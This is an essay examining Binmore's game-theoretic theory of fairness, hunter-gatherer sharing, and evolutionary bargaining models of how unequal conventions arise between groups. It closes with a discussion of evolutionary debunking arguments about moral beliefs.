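The evidence that sharing works as insurance is fairly good. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* holds that hunter-gatherer societies could not survive without food-sharing, which evens out luck in hunting. *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* adds that pooling also protects people against longer shortfalls caused by illness, accidents and disability. In *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation*, researchers searched for networks that combine equal access to food with low individual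 risk. When food was scarce and uncertain, the best networks consisted of close-knit clusters, much like the household clusters anthropologists have observed.

*Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems* lists several explanations for sharing besides insurance, including help for relatives and the wish to show off one's foraging skill. Another is tolerated scrounging, in which people with more food let those with less take some, whether or not they have received anything in return. The case in which Eve helps herself to Adam's food looks more like tolerated scrounging than a mutual insurance pact.

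The inference from similar customs to shared genes is weaker still. Ślepowroński points out that nearly all recent foragers live in places where farming is difficult, and that most of Binmore's examples come from societies that eat their food within days of getting it. People who face the same problem could arrive at the same custom without a special genetic disposition. Binmore accepts that treating modern foragers as models of prehistoric ones is risky.

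The societies are also less uniform and less equal than his summary suggests. Ślepowroński cites anthropological work that places them along a spectrum, and *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* notes that even among the highly egalitarian Hadza of Tanzania, men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that foragers restrain would-be leaders through mockery, ostracism and, as a last resort, killing. If equality takes this much effort to maintain, people's desire to dominate may be as natural as their desire for fairness.

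Boehm's findings also raise a problem about enforcement. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore counts fear of ridicule and ostracism as external enforcement, and says that strong peer pressure would have led to utilitarian norms. Yet foragers, his best example of egalitarian norms, put one another under very strong peer pressure. He could reply that their punishments are part of the equilibrium, since each person joins in only because it is in their interest. But the same is true of the police and judges in his account of the state, so he needs a clearer test of when enforcement counts as external.

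Even if a disposition to share equally is genetic, it need not come from the original position. Skyrms's models produce equal division without any imagined bargain. In the earlier example with equal luck, a utilitarian rule with equal indices also gives equal shares, because food benefits people more when they have little of it.

Foragers who differ in skill provide a better test. If Adam is the lucky one on three days out of four, and he and Eve have equal indices, the proportional solution gives him about 83 per cent of the food, whoever caught it. Egalitarian foragers tend to play down differences in ability instead of rewarding them so heavily. Binmore could explain this by giving good hunters a lower index, or by saying that Adam's disagreement payoff is much lower than 1.5 because the others would take his catch if he tried to keep it. The second explanation fits the reports of tolerated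 theft, and it implies that equal sharing reflects the group's power over its best hunters.

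## How power enters Binmore's fairness norm

If foragers share equally because the group could take a good hunter's catch anyway, their fairness norm depends on what people have the power to do to one another. Binmore thinks this is true of fairness norms in general. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, he interprets the blindfold of the traditional figure of Justice as the veil of ignorance, her scales as a way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and her sword as the power without which her judgements would have no effect. He argues that fairness evolved to select one of the many ways in which people's powers can balance, whereas moral philosophers, he says, usually assume that it exists to overrule power.

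Power can enter Binmore's theory through the agreements people can sustain, the status quo from which they measure their gains, and the social indices their culture supplies. All three may favour the same person, but different changes affect each of them.

### Sustainable agreements

Binmore's 2005 book *Natural Justice*, as quoted by Ślepowroński in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, treats power as part of the rules of the game of life, which set who can do what and when. These rules determine which outcomes can be equilibria, so power affects the "size and shape" of the set of feasible social contracts.

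Part of this effect comes from the folk theorem. A person who is hard to punish has a high minimax payoff, and an arrangement that gives them less than that can't be an equilibrium. But this limit affects fairness less than one might expect if the status quo is itself an equilibrium. Everyone then already gets at least their minimax payoff, and would still do so under any agreement that makes everyone better off. A fairness norm that starts from the status quo would therefore never choose the arrangements that the limit excludes.

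Power over which improvements are available matters more. In the Meeting Game, where Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2 if they don't meet, equal indices lead to location 6, where each gains 24. If Adam's family owned the first six places and could turn Eve away, location 7 would come closest to equal gains among the remaining places. Adam would then get 6 more units than at location 6 and Eve 4 fewer, even though the indices and the payoffs from not meeting would be unchanged.

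### The status quo

Binmore borrows Hobbes's term "state of nature" for the current arrangements from which people measure their gains. People may now get much more than the least that others could hold them to. Suppose custom gives Adam 16, although Eve could hold him to 4 by withdrawing all cooperation. An arrangement worth 6 to Adam could last if the two arrived at it, but he would not agree to give up 16 for it. The fairness norm protects his 16 and divides only what the two can add to the status quo. Ślepowroński lists birth, naked force, bargaining power and intelligence among the inequalities that Binmore's version of the original position leaves in place.

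### Where the social indices end up

Binmore thinks people pick up the indices they apply to strangers by unconsciously imitating those they admire, so the indices can change over time.

Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, argues that in a fixed context, social evolution will alter people's views of one another's worth until the proportional solution coincides with the Nash bargaining solution. He cites the second volume of *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, from 1998, and repeats the claim in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*. He therefore holds that fairness eventually reproduces the result of open bargaining, although he limits his prediction of the indices to "ideal conditions".

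If s_A and s_E are the status quo payoffs and n_A and n_E are the payoffs at the Nash solution, the indices should settle at the ratio

w_A/w_E = (n_A − s_A)/(n_E − s_E).

The 2001 paper inverts this ratio, contradicting its earlier definition. In the Meeting Game, the Nash solution is location 7, where Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20, so the matching indices are 3 to 2. Dividing each gain by its index gives 10 for both, and the proportional rule selects location 7.

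The utilitarian rule with the same indices maximises x_A/3 + x_E/2. This sum is 22⅓ at every location from 3 to 8, compared with 20 at location 2 and 18⅔ at location 9. The rule is indifferent between locations 3 to 8 because Eve loses 2 units for every 3 that Adam gains, and those amounts are equal when weighted by the indices. If the set of possible agreements had a smoothly curved boundary, the utilitarian rule would select only the Nash outcome. Binmore's argument about whether enforcement leads to utilitarian or proportional norms therefore matters much less once the indices have settled.

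The ratio of 3 to 2 depends on the units in which utility is measured, so it does not mean that this society values Adam more than Eve. If Eve's utility units were half the size, her gain at location 7 would be 40 and the matching indices would be 3 to 4, but the meeting place would be the same. Finding a bias would require seeing how the ratio changes when power changes, or comparing it with an independent standard.

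Binmore leaves the derivation to the 1998 book, but the Meeting Game suggests why the Nash outcome might be stable. A move from location 6 to location 7 would increase Adam's gain by a quarter and reduce Eve's by a sixth, so people in Adam's position have more reason to press for the change than people in Eve's have to resist it. At location 7, the trade is even in percentage terms, so neither side has more at stake. This makes the prediction plausible if people influence shared standards in proportion to their stakes. Imitation might not work that way, because the people everyone admires could all be in Adam's position.

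### When the balance of power changes

The table shows how the Nash outcome and the matching indices respond to several changes in Adam's power.

| Situation | Nash outcome | Gains (Adam, Eve) | Matching indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam gets 4 from not meeting | Location 7 | 30, 20 | 3 to 2 |
| Adam gets 16 from not meeting | Location 8 | 24, 16 | 3 to 2 |
| Adam gets 28 from not meeting | Location 8 | 12, 16 | 3 to 4 |
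| Adam gets 4, but is the stronger bargainer | Location 8 | 36, 16 | 9 to 4 |

When Adam's payoff from not meeting rises from 4 to 16, the Nash outcome moves to location 8, but the matching indices stay at 3 to 2. If Adam and Eve applied their old indices to the new status quo, they would go straight to location 8. Adam's added power affects the outcome only through the status quo, so Eve could lose 4 units without anyone changing their view of what she deserves.

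A further rise to 28, however, leaves the Nash outcome at location 8, because the next step would take 10 units from Eve and give Adam only 4. Adam now gains 12 and Eve gains 16, so the matching indices fall to a ratio of 3 to 4. Until the norm's indices adjust, the couple would meet at location 9 on twelve days out of nineteen and at location 8 on the rest. Eve would average about 11.7, well below the 18 she could get by open bargaining. A fairness norm that lags behind changes in power can therefore harm the weaker party as well as protect her.

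In the last row, Adam has the same fallback as at first but is more patient, so the weighted Nash solution squares his gain. The status quo and the available places have not changed, so a proportional norm could reflect his patience only through the indices, which would have to reach 9 to 4. This goes beyond Binmore's stated claim, which concerns the ordinary Nash solution and so treats the two bargainers as equally strong.

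Slow-moving indices do not explain why people in experiments adjust less to unequal disagreement payoffs than the Nash solution predicts. Suppose the indices give a player a fixed fraction k of the gains from agreement, and that players value money in proportion to the amount. Adding a pound to the player's own disagreement payoff raises their share by 1 − k pounds, and adding a pound to the other player's lowers it by k pounds. The sizes of these effects add up to 1 for any value of k, the same total that the Nash solution predicts. For Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects in Aberdeen, the total was between 0.25 and 0.87.

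Binmore could say that the subjects did not treat their disagreement payoffs as the status quo, perhaps out of a habit of equal division from everyday life. He could also say that they gave the better-placed player a lower index. With disagreement payoffs of £4 and £2, an even split of £10 gives gains of £1 and £3, which requires indices in the ratio 1 to 3. Either explanation would make the theory consistent with an even split, but the theory did not predict one.

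### High status and smaller shares

In his lecture, Binmore predicts that people will always consider it fair for a person of high social status to get a smaller share than someone of lower status, though how much smaller will depend on the culture. This seems at first to conflict with his account of power, but it would fit a lower index for the better-placed player. More generally, he predicts that fairness norms in all well-established societies will respond in the same direction to changes in need, ability, effort and status. He leaves the argument for this to *Natural Justice*.

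In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, though, Binmore says that a person's fair share of a scarce dish depends on their place in the pecking order. His example is a poor relative in the eighteenth century, merely tolerated at the table, who would regret taking too much of a favourite dish. Here, low status seems to mean a smaller share.

The Meeting Game suggests one way to reconcile the two claims. Between the first and third rows of the table, Adam's position without an agreement improves and his matching index falls from 3/2 to 3/4 of Eve's. His gain from the agreement drops by 60 per cent and Eve's by 20 per cent, but he ends up with 40 units instead of 34, while she ends up with 18 instead of 22. A person who becomes more powerful can therefore receive a smaller share of the gains from an agreement and still end up better off.

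This reading fits the dinner party only if the relative's gain includes being invited at all. Otherwise, someone with so little to fall back on should get a larger helping. Or "status" may mean wealth in one passage and influence over the other guests in the other. Unless status is measured independently of the shares people receive, Binmore could explain either a large or a small helping for the poor relative.

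### A veil that leaves power in place

Binmore's critics object that he brings back the influence of status, which Rawls designed the original position to exclude. According to Ślepowroński, the philosopher Christoph Schmidt-Petri argued in 2006 that once unequal indices have rescaled the payoffs, the "egalitarian" outcome may have very little to do with equality of anything. It also allows inequalities that many egalitarians would regard as morally arbitrary. Utilitarians would object too, since they have philosophical reasons for counting everyone's utility equally, and Binmore discards those reasons in favour of whatever social evolution produces.

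Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, bases his objection on Amartya Sen's argument that people at the bottom of a society adapt to their situation, partly because they must to survive. Qizilbash argues that this is a problem for Binmore because social evolution forms the empathetic preferences that people use to compare one another's well-being. Suppose that women in a society have learned to make do with little, and that everyone, including the women, has come to regard a small gain for a woman as equal to a large gain for a man. A person behind Binmore's veil would not know whether they were a man or a woman, but would still compare gains in the way they had learned, and so could accept an agreement that gave women very little.

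This seems to me the stronger of the two objections, because it applies even if everyone sincerely endorses the outcome. But to show that the comparison is distorted, Qizilbash needs another way to judge how well off the women are. Sen's own approach looks at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they are well nourished. Binmore denies that any such standard has authority beyond the preferences of those who favour it.

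Schmidt-Petri's comments appeared in a 2006 symposium on *Natural Justice*. Binmore's response, also titled *Natural Justice* (2006), addresses only points he thought the commentators might have misunderstood. His lecture answers the general objection more directly. He accepts that people's standards of comparison will "necessarily reflect the underlying power structure of a society", and says that one might well wish they were different. But he argues that people will not accept a reform as fair if its benefits and burdens seem unfair by their existing standards. He therefore thinks telling people how they ought to compare utilities only gets in the way of practical reformers. His examples of reforms for which societies were not ready are the abolition of slavery in Aristotle's time and the emancipation of women in Spinoza's.

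This is an adequate defence of a descriptive theory. If people's comparisons reflect power, a theory of how they judge fairness should include that fact, however unwelcome it is. But the answer gives a person with a low index no reason to accept the comparison, and it understates what moral argument can do. If people learn their indices by imitating those they admire, an admired moralist could change the indices by arguing for different ones. Binmore's theory implies that, in a fixed context, the indices would then drift back towards the Nash outcome unless the balance of power also changed. Reformers would therefore need to secure new laws or better fallback positions for the weaker party before that happened.

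### Malleable motives

Another objection is that human motives are more malleable than Binmore allows. His conclusions are hard to avoid if people are mainly self-interested. But culture might produce people who see themselves as no different from anyone else when certain vital interests are at stake, and treat those interests as rights. They would feel guilty about cheating, so a utilitarian outcome could be a fair and efficient equilibrium of the game of life.

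The Meeting Game can represent a conscience of this kind. Suppose Adam feels guilty whenever an agreement leaves Eve with fewer than 25 units, and each missing unit reduces his payoff by 2. Location 7 is then worth 28 to him instead of 34, and location 8 is worth 26 instead of 40. The Nash solution and the unweighted utilitarian choice both move to location 6, and the matching indices become equal. Eve does better even though she has no more power over Adam than before.

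Binmore's mathematics can accommodate this result, because payoffs need not reflect only self-interest. The objection mainly challenges his further claim that fairness follows the balance of power between self-interested people. *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design* (2006) defends Binmore against Gintis and Seabright, partly by combining his theory with research on how people evolved as cultural beings, and suggests that the theory can give culture a larger role.

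But malleable motives can also support inequality. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, Gintis includes identification with one's own group among the social motives humans have evolved, and this motive can make people generous to insiders and harsh to outsiders. If Adam could be taught to feel guilty when Eve has too little, Eve could also be taught to feel guilty for asking for more. If guilt reduced her payoff by 2 units for each unit she received above 18, location 7 would be worth only 14 to her, and both the Nash and utilitarian solutions would move to location 8, which Adam prefers. The objection therefore needs an account of who shapes people's consciences and why those with the most influence would teach equal concern.

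## How conventions come to favour the stronger group

Binmore's Adam and Eve bargain as two individuals, and the players in Skyrms's models cannot tell one another apart. In most societies, though, people can see each other's gender or caste, and they may demand more from some groups than from others. Visible groups make unequal conventions much easier to establish, even when the groups are equally powerful. If one group is stronger, the convention is more likely to favour it, but a member's share may have little to do with their own bargaining position.

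### How a label breaks the tie

In the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, the mixture of 3s and 7s corrects itself, because people who demand 7 earn less as they become more common. The mixture does not correct itself in meetings between two groups, such as greens and yellows. Both groups might start at the balance point, with four sevenths demanding 7, until by chance a few more greens demand 7. This hurts only the yellows who demand 7, since greens are not bargaining with one another here. More yellows then settle for 3, which makes demanding 7 more profitable for greens. The process continues until every green demands 7 from yellows and every yellow demands 3 from greens. A yellow who then asks for more than 3 gets nothing, so no yellow can gain by changing alone.

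Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, describe group membership as a way to break the symmetry between two bargainers. In a population without groups, only a convention that everyone demands half guarantees that any two people will divide the resource exactly. Between two groups, a convention that one group demands a fixed larger share and the other demands the rest works just as well, so equal division is no longer the only convention that wastes nothing.

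*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulated 100 players who demanded 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a resource. The players were split evenly into two types that differed only in a meaningless tag. Each player remembered twenty past demands. Players usually chose the demand that would have done best against those they remembered from their current partner's type, but one time in five they chose at random.

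In one run, the players were dividing almost equally both within and between the types after 150 rounds. In another, after 225 rounds, each type shared equally among its own members, but one type took about 70 per cent when dealing with the other. A third run produced what Axtell and colleagues call a divided underclass, in which the dominant type shared equally among its own members, while members of the other type yielded to it and repeatedly failed to agree among themselves. In all three runs, the players responded sensibly to what they had experienced.

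Unequal conventions depend on markers that people cannot easily change. In her survey, O'Connor describes models by Popa and colleagues in which players can change their markers. Unequal conventions do not last in these models, because members of the worse-off group adopt the other group's marker. Such conventions are also less likely to arise if people often misjudge who belongs to which group. An advantaged group therefore has a reason to favour markers that are easy to see and hard to change. Bright and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why race became a basis for oppression.

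### Unequal work and unequal pay

Unequal shares can be fair if one side did more work, so Cochran and O'Connor added a stage in which the players produce the resource. Each player does a little, a moderate amount or a lot of work, and keeps free time worth 6, 5 or 4 units. The project succeeds if both do a moderate amount or if one does a lot. Each player then demands 4, 5 or 6 of the 10 units it produces. The two groups are identical, and players imitate successful members of their own group.

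The table shows how often each convention emerged between the groups. In the second version, players could base their demands on how much their partner had worked.

| Convention between the groups | Demands ignore partner's work | Demands can depend on partner's work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal work, equal pay | 20.0% | 31.4% |
| More work, more pay | 11.4% | 3.0% |
| Equal work, unequal pay | 16.6% | 4.3% |
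| More work, equal pay | 33.4% | 46.2% |
| More work, less pay | 18.6% | 5.8% |

In the remaining 9 per cent or so of runs of the second version, members of one group varied in how hard they worked, and the harder workers got more. Still, 56 per cent of all runs of that version ended with one group receiving less for its work than the other, compared with 69 per cent in the first version. Being able to reward effort made it rare for one group to receive less for the same work, but more common for one group to do extra work for the same reward.

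The groups did not differ in power, skill or preferences, so the inequality came from the labels. In 60 per cent of runs with a population not divided into groups, everyone did a moderate amount of work and took half. In another 27 per cent, everyone took half, though some worked harder than others.

These figures are shares of starting states, so they have the same weakness as the figures for Skyrms's models. They also vary with how people learn. When Cochran and O'Connor used a population of ten people who responded to their own memories instead of imitating others, 51 per cent of runs ended with rewards in line with work. Larger populations were more likely to settle on equal work and equal pay.

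### Why rare errors favour the Nash bargain

Axtell and colleagues built on a bargaining model that Young published in 1993. In each round of Young's model, a member of one group bargains with a member of another. Each looks at a limited sample of the other group's past demands and chooses the demand that would have done best against it. Occasionally someone makes an error and demands something else. A convention lasts until enough errors appear in people's samples to change their best reply, so the conventions that take the most errors to change tend to last longest.

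Suppose that each player in the three-demand game looks at twenty past demands. Under equal division, a player has reason to drop from 5 to 3 only if at least eight of the twenty were for 7. Under the unequal convention, a player on the favoured side has reason to drop from 7 to 5 once six of the twenty were for 5. As errors become rarer, eight errors become much less likely than six, so equal division prevails in the long run.

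With finer divisions, the same reasoning leads to the Nash bargaining solution. Let greens receive x out of 10, and let d_G and d_Y be the disagreement payoffs of greens and yellows. Suppose that a fraction p of the yellows in a green's sample asked for a small amount δ too much. If the green keeps demanding x, the expected payoff is

x(1 − p) + p·d_G,

while dropping the demand to x − δ gives x − δ for certain. The green therefore gives way when p is greater than δ/(x − d_G). In the same way, a yellow gives way when more than δ/(10 − x − d_Y) of the greens in the sample asked for too much. The side with the larger gain gives way first because it loses more when bargaining fails. The hardest convention to dislodge is the one at which the two thresholds are equal, so both sides have the same gain.

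If greens have a disagreement payoff of 4 and yellows have 0, an even split gives greens a gain of 1 and yellows a gain of 5. When δ is 0.1, yellows start to ask for less if just over 2 per cent of greens ask for too much, whereas greens keep their demand until 10 per cent of yellows ask for too much. If greens get 7 and yellows get 3, both thresholds are about 3.3 per cent. This split is the Nash solution when people value the resource in proportion to its amount. If extra units matter less to people the more they have, the thresholds depend on utility, and the most durable convention is still the one with the largest product of the two groups' gains in utility.

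In Young's model, the side with more information also gets a larger share. If greens sample 200 past demands and yellows sample 100, with no disagreement payoffs, then at an even split it takes about four errors to make a green change its demand but only two for a yellow. At two thirds for greens and one third for yellows, it takes three errors for either. The sample sizes act as the bargaining strengths in the weighted Nash solution.

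*Evolutionary bargaining games* (1991) also finds conditions under which small random disturbances lead to the Nash solution in the demand game. Binmore expects fairness norms to reach the same solution as people's social indices adjust, but Young's players reach it without a veil of ignorance or any comparison of utilities. This makes it more plausible that conventions eventually reflect power, because the prediction does not depend on Binmore's account of moral psychology.

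The move to equal division can take a very long time, though. Axtell and colleagues tried to measure how long a class system took to give way to it, but the change was too rare to study, even with ten players of each type, a memory of ten demands and random choices a tenth of the time. Over any period that matters to the people involved, their convention may depend more on early accidents than on the long-run tendency Young's theorem describes.

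The theorem also requires that players only react to the past. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) point out in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* that a player might gain by doing something cleverer than replying to recent demands.

### When one group has more to fall back on

Power also matters over shorter periods. According to O'Connor's survey, Justin Bruner and O'Connor modelled two groups in which every member of one had a higher disagreement payoff. The stronger group ended up making the high demand more often, and the difference grew with its advantage. Its members had little to gain from low demands, so they were slower to adopt them.

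Suppose each player can demand 4, 5 or 6 out of 10, and a partner is equally likely to make each demand. A demand of 4 always succeeds, a demand of 5 succeeds two times in three, and a demand of 6 succeeds one time in three. A player gets the disagreement payoff when bargaining fails, so the expected payoff from demanding 5 or 6 depends on how large the disagreement payoff is.

| Disagreement payoff | Demand 4 | Demand 5 | Demand 6 |
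|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.33 | 4 |

The weaker player does best by demanding 4 and the stronger by demanding 5. The weaker player earns half as much by demanding 6 as by making a safe demand, while the stronger player earns no less by demanding 6 than by demanding 4. High demands therefore disappear quickly from the weaker group and last longer in the stronger one.

The advantage then tends to grow. A stronger player does better by demanding 6 than 5 once partners who demand 4 outnumber those who demand 5 by more than two to one. Without a disagreement payoff, the ratio would have to exceed five to one. A weaker player does better by demanding 4 than 5 once more than a fifth of partners demand 6, but for a stronger player this is true only once more than half do.

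The resulting convention need not favour the stronger group. If the weaker group happens to meet few high demands early on, its members may learn to demand half or more, and the stronger group then does best to accept those demands. The survey also describes models in which a group that does well now has a higher disagreement payoff later. In these models, one group always gained a lasting advantage, and it was very likely to be the group that started out stronger.

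The Nash solution alone would not necessarily preserve one group's advantage. If everyone's disagreement payoff were half of what they received last time, the gap between the two sides' shares would halve with each new bargain. For an advantage to last, the better-off group has to build up savings, or a convention has to keep that group's share high.

### A few powerful members

In Bruner and O'Connor's model, all members of a group are equally powerful, which is seldom true of real groups. Women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework, although a bargain between two individuals with equal disagreement payoffs should divide it evenly. LaCroix and O'Connor's *Power by Association* (2022) offers an explanation in which people learn from dealing with powerful members of a group and then treat the other members the same way.

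The simulations used two groups of equal size, with 10, 20, 40 or 100 players in total and memories of between five and twenty demands. Each combination of settings was run 1,000 times. Everyone had a disagreement payoff of 0 except a few powerful members of one group. In a population of ten, a single powerful member made the whole group more likely to end up demanding 6 and less likely to end up demanding 4. One powerful member had less effect in larger populations, but four in a population of forty had a stronger effect than one in ten.

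Consider a player whose last four partners demanded 5, 6, 6 and 6. With a disagreement payoff of zero, demanding 4 would have earned 16 units over those four meetings, demanding 5 would have earned 5, and demanding 6 would have earned nothing. For a more powerful player, with a disagreement payoff of 4, the totals would have been 16, 17 and 16. The powerful player therefore demands 5, and the partner, who had learned to expect 4, begins to remember higher demands. In LaCroix and O'Connor's example, a few more demands of this kind reverse the roles completely. The partner then applies the same expectations to other members of the powerful player's group.

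The effect was strongest when the powerful members' disagreement payoff was at least 4, because they then had no incentive to accept a share of 4. But it also appeared at lower disagreement payoffs, where they would still have accepted a convention that gave them the smaller share.

LaCroix and O'Connor then changed who learned from whom. When players had permanent partners from the start, only the powerful members gained. In another version, players met at random for 100 rounds before pairing off, and the powerful members had a disagreement payoff of 4.5. In that version, 90 per cent of the powerful members ended up demanding 6, as did 31 per cent of the other members of their group, about twice as many as when nobody was powerful. The advantage also persisted when players remembered each partner separately, as long as they drew on their experience of the group when they met someone new.

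The effect of powerful members on a convention also depends on how visible they are. In another version, both groups had four powerful members, but people in one group met or observed the other group's powerful members twice as often. The group with the more visible powerful members still gained an advantage, even though the groups' actual disagreement payoffs were the same.

In these models, unlike in Binmore's theory and the Nash solution, a convention can reflect the relative power of two groups without reflecting the relative power of the individuals it is applied to. In one version, members of one group had an average disagreement payoff of 3 and members of the other had an average of 2, with individual variation in both. Some members of the weaker group had to accept the small share from partners whose disagreement payoffs were lower than their own. If people come to regard such a convention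 as fair, what they call fair in a particular case is weak evidence of which party is stronger.

### When learning quickly is a disadvantage

Learning quickly can be a disadvantage because the player who adjusts first may settle for less. Biologists call this the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen effect, where fast adaptation helps. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

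Bruner noticed that a minority can end up conceding to the majority because its members adapt faster. In a population of 100 with ten minority members, where everyone meets at random, about 91 per cent of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, but only about 10 per cent of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. Minority members therefore learn how to deal with the majority about nine times as fast as the majority learns to deal with them.

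O'Connor tested this in populations of 10, 20 and 100, with between half and nine tenths of the players in the larger group. The larger group became more likely to end up with the high demand as its share grew, if the low demand was at least 3 out of 10. When the low demand was 1 or 2, the effect reversed and the minority did better.

The reversal occurs because the set of possible demands determines whether the low or the high one earns more at the start, when demands are random. If the possible demands are 3, 5 and 7, demanding 3 earns 3 and demanding 7 earns 2.33 on average, so players who learn quickly have more reason to move towards the low demand. If they are 2, 5 and 8, the low demand earns 2 and the high one earns 2.67 on average. Fast learners are then more likely to move towards the high demand, and the slower group adapts to them.

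The effect thus does not always disadvantage minorities, but O'Connor finds that caution and suspicion both make their outcomes worse. When players dislike risk, low demands become more attractive. For example, with a utility of 3·ln(x + 1) for x units, demanding 2 is worth 3.30 at the start, while demanding 8 is worth only 2.20. The minority then loses even in the game where it would otherwise have gained. Poorer people tend to be more averse to risk, so a minority that is already poor is especially vulnerable.

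Suspicion between groups can favour the majority by making players more likely to open with a high demand against the other group. In a population of twenty with two minority members and a low demand of 3, the majority ended up with the high demand in about 20 per cent of runs when first demands were random. This share rose to about 85 per cent as suspicion increased. Both groups were equally suspicious, but the minority met more high demands and gave way sooner.

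Young's result about sample sizes is similar. People who consult a longer record react less to a few unusual demands, so the other side adapts to them. Young also found that the member with the shortest memory determines how steady a group is. A single forgetful member can therefore reduce the whole group's share, just as a few powerful members can raise it in LaCroix and O'Connor's model.

Two experiments offer some support. O'Connor reports that Edoardo Gallo had two networked groups play a demand game and found that groups with fewer connections did worse on average, as one would expect if they saw fewer past demands. Her later survey cites a 2021 experiment by Mohseni and colleagues in which smaller groups also tended to get the worse side of the convention. These results suggest that group size and information can affect bargaining even when the participants have no history of prejudice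 between them. They do not show how much these factors contribute to the disadvantage of real minorities, because those groups often face poverty and hostility as well.

### Possible causes and actual causes

The main objection to all these models is that they show only how inequality could have arisen. LaCroix and O'Connor accept this, and say that real conventions are unlikely to have evolved only through the processes they describe. O'Connor answered "maybe" when the magazine Nautilus asked her whether what happens in such models also happens in the real world.

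A single plausible model is enough to show that equally placed groups can come to be treated unequally without prejudice, coercion or a difference in ability. The result holds whether people learn by imitation or from memory, so it does not depend on one account of how people learn. Poza (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, replicated Axtell and colleagues' simulation in detail, which helps to rule out programming mistakes. But these models all assume visible groups and self-interested learning, and their agreement cannot show that a particular society became unequal in this way.

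Historical cases often have better-documented causes than the ones these models propose. Axtell and colleagues mention the rule that black passengers in the American South sat at the back of the bus, but laws and police enforced that rule, so a model without coercion explains at most part of it. They acknowledge that class systems can also arise by force. O'Connor likewise concedes in a survey that the models leave out the conquest, slavery and killing that the philosopher Charles Mills describes in *The Racial Contract*. Unequal disagreement payoffs can represent a threat of violence, but not the events that gave one group the means to threaten the other.

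Some of the models make testable predictions. If LaCroix and O'Connor are right about housework, couples with similar incomes should divide it less evenly where men in general have much better alternatives than women. If each couple bargained on its own, the position of other men and women would not matter. Inherited attitudes could produce the same pattern, though, so for a convincing test researchers would also need to follow couples as the general position of women changed and measure how quickly the division of housework responded.

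An unequal convention also differs from a norm of fairness. Axtell and colleagues call their conventions norms, but LaCroix and O'Connor think the models are too simple to capture what makes something a norm, since a player who accepts 3 out of 10 need not think this right. Sugden's remarks about drivers suggest how a convention might become a norm. People who have come to expect a certain share may feel wronged when someone refuses them it, and O'Connor cites experiments in which women who asked for more were punished more than men who did the same. If an unequal convention comes to seem fair in this way, people on the favoured side would sincerely regard a demand for equal shares as unfair.

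## Whether explaining a fairness norm justifies or undermines it

Suppose one group has received 7 of every 10 units for so long that both groups call the arrangement fair. A historian then shows them that it began with a run of lucky demands. The group that gets 3 might take this as a reason to stop thinking it fair. But if a neighbouring people who share equally learned that their custom also began by luck, it would be less obvious that they should think any worse of it.

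Philosophers classify such explanations by how they affect the reasons for the belief or practice whose origin they explain. A debunking explanation removes or weakens the reason to hold a belief, a vindicating one supports keeping a belief or practice, and a neutral one leaves the reasons as they were. In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair uses "optimists" for people who think evolution vindicates morality and "pessimists" for people who think it debunks morality. Some optimists claim that evolution supports particular moral beliefs, while others claim only that it supports continuing moral practice.

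### Equal shares among hunters

A band of hunters might split every catch equally and believe that anyone who keeps more does wrong. If the insurance explanation is correct, the custom spread because it protected people against bad luck.

This explanation supports the practice. In the earlier example, an equal split was worth about 1.41 a day to each of two hunters. A hunter who succeeds on a fraction p of days and shares nothing averages 2p, so both gain from sharing as long as neither succeeds on more than about 71 per cent of days. Hunters who learn this have a reason to keep sharing, perhaps a better one than they had before.

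The explanation gives less support to the belief that keeping more is wrong. It is based on hunger, luck and imitation, and would work just as well if nothing were right or wrong. Hunters who thought they had grasped a moral truth that held regardless of what people needed would have some reason to doubt it. The same explanation can therefore justify a practice while undermining a belief about it.

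Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neither supports nor undermines the claim that the attitude is justified, with one exception. If evolution would have given everyone the attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no evidence that it is. If Binmore's scattered foraging peoples all faced the same risk of hunger, they would probably have agreed on equal sharing whether or not it was right. Their agreement would then be no evidence that equal sharing is right, even if they reached it independently.

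Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little. When a belief rests only on intuition, explaining the intuition can remove all the belief's support.

### The debunking argument

Applied to the hunters, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People believe that equal shares are fair because natural selection or imitation favoured those who were disposed to believe it.
2. This process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
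3. The belief therefore lacks support, unless people have an independent reason for it.

The first premise has to rule out other sources of support. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he may later have found good reasons for it, and a critic would still have to answer them. Similarly, hunters who have worked out why sharing protects them no longer depend on the instinct or habit that first made them share.

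The second premise compares evolution to a coin toss. Someone who formed a belief by tossing a coin would have to give it up on realising this, because the toss had no connection with the truth. Evolution does not undermine every belief in this way, since a tendency to believe that a leopard is nearby helps people survive mainly because there often is one. Moral beliefs seem different. As *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* explains, believing that one should care for one's children can increase a person's reproductive success whether or not the belief is true.

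Bargaining models make the second premise more plausible. The same process of imitation can lead one society to equal shares and another to a lasting 7–3 split between groups. If people come to regard whatever they are used to as fair, their convictions will depend on where their society started. Binmore accepts something close to this when he says that other norms would have seemed just as solidly founded. Kahane cites an example from Darwin, who thought that if humans had evolved to live like bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

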